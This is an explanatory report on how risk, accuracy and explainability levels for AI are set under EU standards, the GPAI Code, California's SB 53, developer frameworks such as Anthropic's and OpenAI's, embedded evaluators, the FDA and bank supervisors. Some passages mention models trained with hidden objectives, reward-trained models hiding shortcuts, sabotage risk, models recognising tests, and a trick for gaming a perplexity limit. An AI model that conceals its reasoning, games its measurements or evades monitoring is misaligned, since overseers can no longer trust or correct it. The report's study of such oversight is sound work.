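Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment came into force six days before the first of the original dates. Providers had no listed standard to follow at that point. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes in the amendment, including new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office.

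A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. For a tool built on a general-purpose model, the duty to comply will depend largely on whether an update to the model counts as such a change. If it doesn't, the recruitment firm could launch in November 2027 and keep selling its tool without having to comply, even if the tool no longer behaves as it did when the firm first tested it.

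The first standard was EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026 and which took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. It covers quality management, meaning how a company designs, tests and documents its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a fundamental step towards compliance. The standard can make a provider more careful, but even a well-run quality system doesn't show an employer how many good applicants the tool rejects.

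Looking for a quicker route, the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. It rejected the standard for this purpose because the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a company no presumption that it meets the European requirement.

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October. For now, providers of these models can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice.

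### Whether the drafts set levels or methods

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and gives providers a process for setting criteria, testing against them and reviewing them after release. It also calls for providers to consider the state of the art, which it defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research.

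Suppose two firms sell tools for ranking job applicants. One accepts that its tool will wrongly reject 2 per cent of qualified people, and the other accepts 6 per cent. Both could follow the draft standard, because it contains no figure that would rule out 6 per cent. The second firm would need objective criteria to justify its rate, and an annex offers guidance on the evidence for them. How far the legal presumption would protect the firm's choice depends on another annex, which matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. The text may change before the final vote.

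The work on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. JTC 21 appears to have split up a single draft on accuracy and robustness. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, still gives the title of part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* as "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary describes a standard on transparency. DIN expects that draft in January 2027. Accuracy now has its own part 4, which DIN records as begun on 4 August 2026. That leaves just under 16 months for drafting, public comment, a vote and the Commission's assessment before the first high-risk duties apply. The logging draft missed its date for public comment by almost as long.

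StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from a European standards project, gives the planned scope of the accuracy standard as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The project's page on transparency has the same wording. The accuracy requirements will probably cover how providers should choose, measure and report accuracy. They could in principle include minimum scores, but a standard for every sector can hardly fix one error rate for marking exams, ranking applicants and assessing asylum claims. The same reasoning applies to robustness.

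The Commission's checklist for assessing standards also favours methods over numbers. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not interpret the law. A committee that decided 2 per cent was "appropriate" and 6 per cent was not would arguably be interpreting Article 15. But if the committee leaves the number out, each provider has to choose one, which is the kind of discretion the clarity requirement is meant to remove.

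A standard that sets only methods would still be useful. At present each of the two recruitment firms could define a "qualified" applicant to suit itself. If both had to measure wrongful rejections in the same way, on applicants like those the employer receives, their rates of 2 and 6 per cent would be comparable. An authority could then ask the second firm why it can't do as well as the first.

### The complaint about closed drafting

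Civil society made up only 9 per cent of JTC 21's members, according to a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying (Euronews, January 2025). In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to ensure openness and accountability in the committee's work. It wanted a better balance of interests in the committee. It also wanted the public to be able to read the minutes and working documents, and to know who the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent.

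The group based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argued that the process of writing the standards should be open too.

The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, so the judgments do not cover drafts and minutes. It added that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright in standards and sell them through their national members. The group had also proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule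 would exclude the companies that build AI and much of the technical knowledge the committee needs.

On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is compatible with the figure of 9 per cent, which covers civil society alone. Outsiders can't check either figure against a membership list, because the list on the committee's internal platform omits members' professional affiliations. Some public-interest groups do have influence. An association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk-management and quality standards, and the European consumer body for standardisation has experts in every working group.

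In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies. They pointed to the public comment stage and to efforts beyond their usual practice, including a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, without their consent.

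In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important issues remained. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

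Ombudsman Anjinho's decision of 25 November found no maladministration by the Commission. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which her office announced two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Whether a private committee should make such choices is a separate question. A job applicant can read that the risk-management draft sets no levels, but she can't find out which committee members wanted that or whether anyone proposed a number.

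### A court describes an adequate explanation

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions: "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated the customer's finances as too weak. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained the assessment properly. The authority enforcing that ruling then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing further. The customer challenged this decision, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much the agency had to disclose.

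The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the customer couldn't use either to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented case, the agency might write that the customer scored 580, that the phone company required 600, and that one fewer missed payment would have raised the score to 610.

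The agency could not refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case.

The judgment sets a minimum standard without using a number. An explanation can fail because it contains too little or because nobody can follow it. The words "actually applied" also appear to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match the real process, which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A credit agency with a fixed formula can meet that requirement by recalculating the score with one fact changed. A lender that uses a language model could rerun the application without the missed payment, but it would need many runs because the outcome may vary. The model's own explanation of why it refused the loan would be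 much weaker evidence.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is doubtful whether refusing a €40 refund for a kettle is significant enough. Having an employee sign the decision letter doesn't necessarily exempt a company. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the credit score itself as the decision where a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person plays a real part, but only for high-risk systems and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

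### The American framework and federal law

In the United States, NIST's AI RMF 1.0 similarly describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. NIST expressly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It says organisations should follow existing legal or industry limits and, where there are none, define and document a reasonable tolerance. It does recommend stopping development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring.

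A retailer that set a limit of 2 per cent wrong decisions in its policy and tested for it would be following NIST's framework. So would a rival that set the limit at 8 per cent, if it could give reasons. The European draft on risk management would leave providers much the same freedom. From December 2027, however, a European authority will be able to reject the recruitment firm's judgement and fine the firm. NIST's framework is voluntary, so an American company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

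By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on how reliable or explainable private AI systems must be. Some federal rules for particular sectors apply to AI, such as the requirement that lenders tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not meet the required practices. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, so an agency using an AI assistant to help decide benefit claims would have to choose its own.

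## Levels that AI developers set for their own models

American agencies choose their own error rates under the White House memorandum, and the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have similar freedom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set written limits on the risk they will accept from a new model. European and Californian law now lets officials check parts of this work, but the companies still set the limits. Nearly all of these limits concern catastrophes rather than wrong answers.

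### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but gives little detail on how. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported at the time that Meta refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support.

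For each systemic risk, a signatory normally works through five steps:

1. It defines risk tiers, which are levels of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them (Measure 4.1).
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies that method.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, adding a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, for later improvements to the model, and for safeguards that people may get round.
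4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment (Measure 4.2).
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail, including the margin and the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).

In an invented case, a provider puts a model in its upper tier for cyberattacks if the model breaks into a test network in at least 20 per cent of attempts. A new model succeeds in 12 per cent. The provider adds a margin of 10 percentage points because its testers had only two weeks, so it treats the score as 22 per cent and must apply the upper tier's safeguards. With a margin of 5 points, it could have released the model without them. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't set the size of the margin or the 20 per cent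 threshold. It also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", which make the margin much harder to check.

The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. It receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it considers the provider to be acting in good faith and has received an interim version. The provider may publish just a summary, and has to do so only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

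CSET sees the requirement to define the tiers beforehand as a real improvement, and Koessler and colleagues also favour it. Most companies had not previously defined an acceptable level of risk. But providers still choose the level. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, concluded that existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office can't easily compare companies' results. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological weapons, and a named response for each capability threshold. Both would make it easier to notice that one company tolerates more risk than another, though neither would establish which company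 is right.

### Where reliability and explainability come in

The Code's tiers measure systemic risk, so a model could be in the lowest tier for every risk and still get one in five everyday questions wrong. All signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Appendix 1 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a tendency to hallucinate, "lack of performance reliability" and "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". A provider has to take these sources into account when it identifies the risks of its model.

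However, a source of risk matters under the Code only if it leads to a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread widely. A provider could leave out bad medical advice by arguing that much weaker models also give it, so the risk isn't specific to advanced models, even though a popular chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen could spread widely and the appendix mentions public health. It could make the same argument about the kind of flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. The argument is less convincing for an agent that runs software for a power grid. People would give it that work only because it is so capable, and its mistakes could cut off a city's power.

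The Code requires providers to disclose certain changes in explainability but does not set a level they must reach. Under Measure 7.5, a provider's report must cover developments that materially change the risks, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. Measure 3.5 also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's chain of thought, where one exists, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. A provider could therefore release a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, but it would have to tell the AI Office and would find it harder to argue that it can catch the model misbehaving.

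### How the Code changed and who enforces it

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which took nine months and included several rounds of comment from providers, civil society and researchers. An important change for the fairness of everyday decisions came in March 2025, when the third draft made it optional for providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Earlier drafts had required this of every provider. Under the final text, providers must consider discrimination when they list possible risks, but they don't have to treat it as a systemic risk.

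In a statement published with the final text, the chairs warned that the Code would need more than good drafting. They had assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computation threshold within a few years. They wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

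The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model, including through access to source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider sets its own tiers, but the Commission can reject its reasons for them. To prepare, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the Code. Daws (2026) reported this in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* two days before the powers took effect.

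The AI Office also wants to vet the outside evaluators whose results it will rely on. In July, the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to have expertise in the relevant field and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

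### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Singer and colleagues call its approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

A large developer must publish a framework that sets out its own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. If it breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1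 billion of damage, so small errors such as wrong refunds would not count, even if there were a million of them.

European officials can ask whether a company's level of risk is acceptable, while California's law mainly lets officials ask whether the company told the truth and did what it promised. California's approach gives companies a reason to promise little, because a precise framework is easier to break than a vague one. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

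Singer and colleagues think one of the main choices California still has to make is how detailed these frameworks should be. They also think the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table compares three of these frameworks and the companies' practices on written reasoning. The Google DeepMind column uses the company's September 2025 framework.

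| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research |
| Written reasoning | Has a practice of not training on it | Monitors it, and wants a successor to that method | Does not penalise what a model writes in it |
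| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | Internal safety and compliance councils |

None of the three frameworks sets a minimum for everyday reliability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the most severe potential harms and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects.

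Anthropic's practice is not to train on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, but it does not guarantee this. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to a model's safety documentation saying that it had continued this practice. Redwood Research described how some later models' reasoning was nevertheless exposed to the reward process by mistake.

Measure 8.1 of the Code separates four jobs: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring how well others manage it, and giving the board independent assurance. Appointing a single person with a safety title is therefore not enough. A provider that follows the model arrangement assigns the monitoring to an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. The European Commission's legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), concentrates on this measure because it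 needs the most clarification.

Some developers set fairly exact levels. Under Anthropic's current policy, AI has reached the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if better methods and more computation normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

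A developer can define a level exactly and still be unsure whether a model has reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an additional safeguard.

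### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The February 2026 version dropped that unilateral commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

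It argues that an unconditional promise to stop could make the world less safe, because the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused to improve its safeguards and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models.

The conclusion depends on the careful company doing more good by staying at the frontier than harm by speeding up the race, and a company is badly placed to judge that about itself. Every developer can also point to the others, and if they all do, nobody stops, even when each would prefer a general pause. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. It has also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. These partly answer the objection, but somebody has to verify what the competitors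 do. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers.

Google and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

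Commentators disagree about Anthropic's rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points can be right, since an honest new policy doesn't compensate people who acted on the old one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Any company can do that, but the earlier policy had limited when Anthropic could continue.

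The company has tightened other parts of the policy. It now publishes reports, with some redactions, on the risks of all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect part of the board, has been able to request an external review of those reports, and the reviewers need its approval.

Anthropic has also signed the European Code. Under Measure 4.2, it still may not proceed with a model in Europe if it finds the model's systemic risks unacceptable, even if every competitor proceeds. However, Anthropic sets the criteria for deciding which risks are unacceptable.

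### Amodei's goal for interpretability

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He set a goal for interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal workings, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI because he expected extremely powerful systems to arrive soon and thought it unacceptable for people to know so little about how those systems work.

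There was already some evidence that examining a model's internals could help. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, did not. Because the successful teams had both, the exercise doesn't show how much they would have found through interpretability alone.

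The word "most" is the difficult part of the goal. To calculate the share of problems that a method detects, researchers need to know the total, and nobody has a list of all of a model's problems. They can instead plant problems and count how many the method finds. If it found 40 of 50, the detection rate would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent. That rate would apply only to problems like the planted ones. Problems that arise by accident in training may be harder to find, particularly if nobody has anticipated them.

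In its current policy, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability. The policy doesn't specify what share of problems the methods must detect, or bar the release of a model if they detect too few. As of December 2026, the goal is therefore still a research target, not an acceptability threshold. To make it a threshold, Anthropic would have to publish the kinds of planted problem, the required detection rate and what happens if a method falls short.

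### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

A company can avoid pausing alone if its competitors accept the same limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure for such an agreement and reports OpenAI's own results on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i, then

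L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ

perplexity = eᴸ

L is the log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a maximum level of ability corresponds to a minimum perplexity.

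Pachocki regards training better predictors as the main source of surprising new abilities. He expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to recognise tests more often. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

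On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Before anyone passes each threshold, they want proof that safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair for now, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone,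 although OpenAI could hardly set a common number before its rivals had replied.

A limit on perplexity would catch improvements in training methods that a limit on training operations, the measure used in the AI Act, would miss. A model trained by a better method can have a lower perplexity after the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who says that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently.

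Comparing companies is harder, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with the sum of −ln pᵢ equal to 130 for both. If the first model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 200, they score 130/130 = 1.0 and 130/200 = 0.65. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would disadvantage Anthropic in this way, because its models use many more tokens per word. Companies could solve this part of the problem by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing on the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

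A company could also get round the perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter "Z". If 1 token in 100 contains a z, and a developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a probability of e⁻³⁰, L rises by about 0.3. A model that would have scored 0.65 then scores about 0.95, well within the limit, despite losing almost no ability. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

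### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that the measure is an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

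Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures only the result of the first stage. Kaplan's data show how much that leaves out:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
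| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

A limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A model trained for reward can learn to take shortcuts and, as Google's accident showed, to stop mentioning them. Companies could also use the pause to find better training methods, then make a larger jump when the limit rose.

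These objections are strong against using perplexity alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which called for "perplexity and other measurements"; he had also named the neglect of later training as a difficulty. Kaplan also wants several measures, including a model's overall ability after all its training. The two companies agree that developers should share such data and pace their progress, but they have not agreed on a number, the other measurements, or who would check them.

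The milestone for lifting the limit would also need a definition. If developers may continue once they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, they are in effect setting a minimum level of explainability for the most advanced models. They would have to decide what share of misbehaviour the new method must detect, and on which tests. Otherwise a company could declare the milestone reached as soon as waiting became expensive. Even a well-designed limit would not show whether the advice the patient gets on ibuprofen is safe, because a model can predict text extremely well and still give dangerous answers.

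### Outside assessors inside the companies

Verifying a company's claims about its own levels requires access to its models, staff and records. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's, and likened them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

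OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

METR's assessors are only partly like bank examiners. Bank examiners have legal powers and can stay even if the bank dislikes their findings. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines, so a company that disliked its reports might decline to continue. The arrangement is still much better than an evaluation from outside, because assessors can ask staff what they tested and compare the answers with internal records.

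METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. The report contained no specific redactions on which Anthropic had asked for comment, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, such as internal tests of how well AI does research. METR tries to mark each place where this evidence influenced its own conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions they must take on trust, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports them.

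The European Code gives some outside evaluators firmer protections. A provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, or train its models on their tests without permission. It may delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing them would materially increase a systemic risk.

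## Levels set by sector regulators, courts and the organisations that use AI

Once an organisation has chosen a use for a general-purpose model, the organisation and its regulator can list the mistakes that matter there and decide how many to allow. Regulators in medicine, banking and aviation have long done this for narrower systems, but they are still working out what to ask of products built on general-purpose models.

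### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer states the device's medical use and supplies evidence, and the FDA judges whether it is strong enough for the risk the device poses.

The resulting levels can be exact. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Before its trial, the developers set targets of detecting more than mild disease in at least 85 per cent of patients who had it and correctly ruling it out in at least 82.5 per cent of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported results of 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, and the FDA authorised the system.

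A device built on a language model is harder to test this way. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testers to cover a representative sample (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

The FDA is considering a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) describes two parts, benchmark tests and clinical confirmation. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can diagnose a rare disease can nearly always read a dosage label. AI systems' abilities are more uneven, so a good score on hard questions is weaker evidence that they can answer easy ones, and clinical confirmation would have to make up for that.

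The amount of evidence could depend on what the device does, from giving information to acting on its own, and on the harm if someone relies on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much testing each combination of function and potential harm needs, or settled which functions count as devices. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the discussion paper, stresses that the paper is neither final nor draft guidance.

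The FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. The model's developer could file confidential information for manufacturers to refer to, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective, and to notice when the developer changed the model. A patient who asks a general chatbot about ibuprofen may be relying on answers the FDA has never examined.

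### Bank models

American supervisors let each bank choose its own levels. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank generally validates a model before using it, then compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the errors exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

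If a model predicts that 4 per cent of borrowers will default and 6 per cent do, a bank that allows a gap of 1 percentage point would have to review the model, while a bank that allows 3 points could keep using it. The main check on a lax threshold is what the agencies call "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance isn't enforceable, but supervisors can act if a bank manages a model so badly that the bank breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

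The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of this guidance because it is new and changing quickly. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to such AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC now uses that term for AI in general, not just for systems more capable than people.

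The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, not by how advanced they are. A simple program that can move money may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, but the framework creates no requirements for banks. An examiner could ask why a bank lets its payment agent get one transfer in 5,000 wrong, but the OCC has set no acceptable error rate for comparison. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published similar guidance for examiners, with questions, document lists and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

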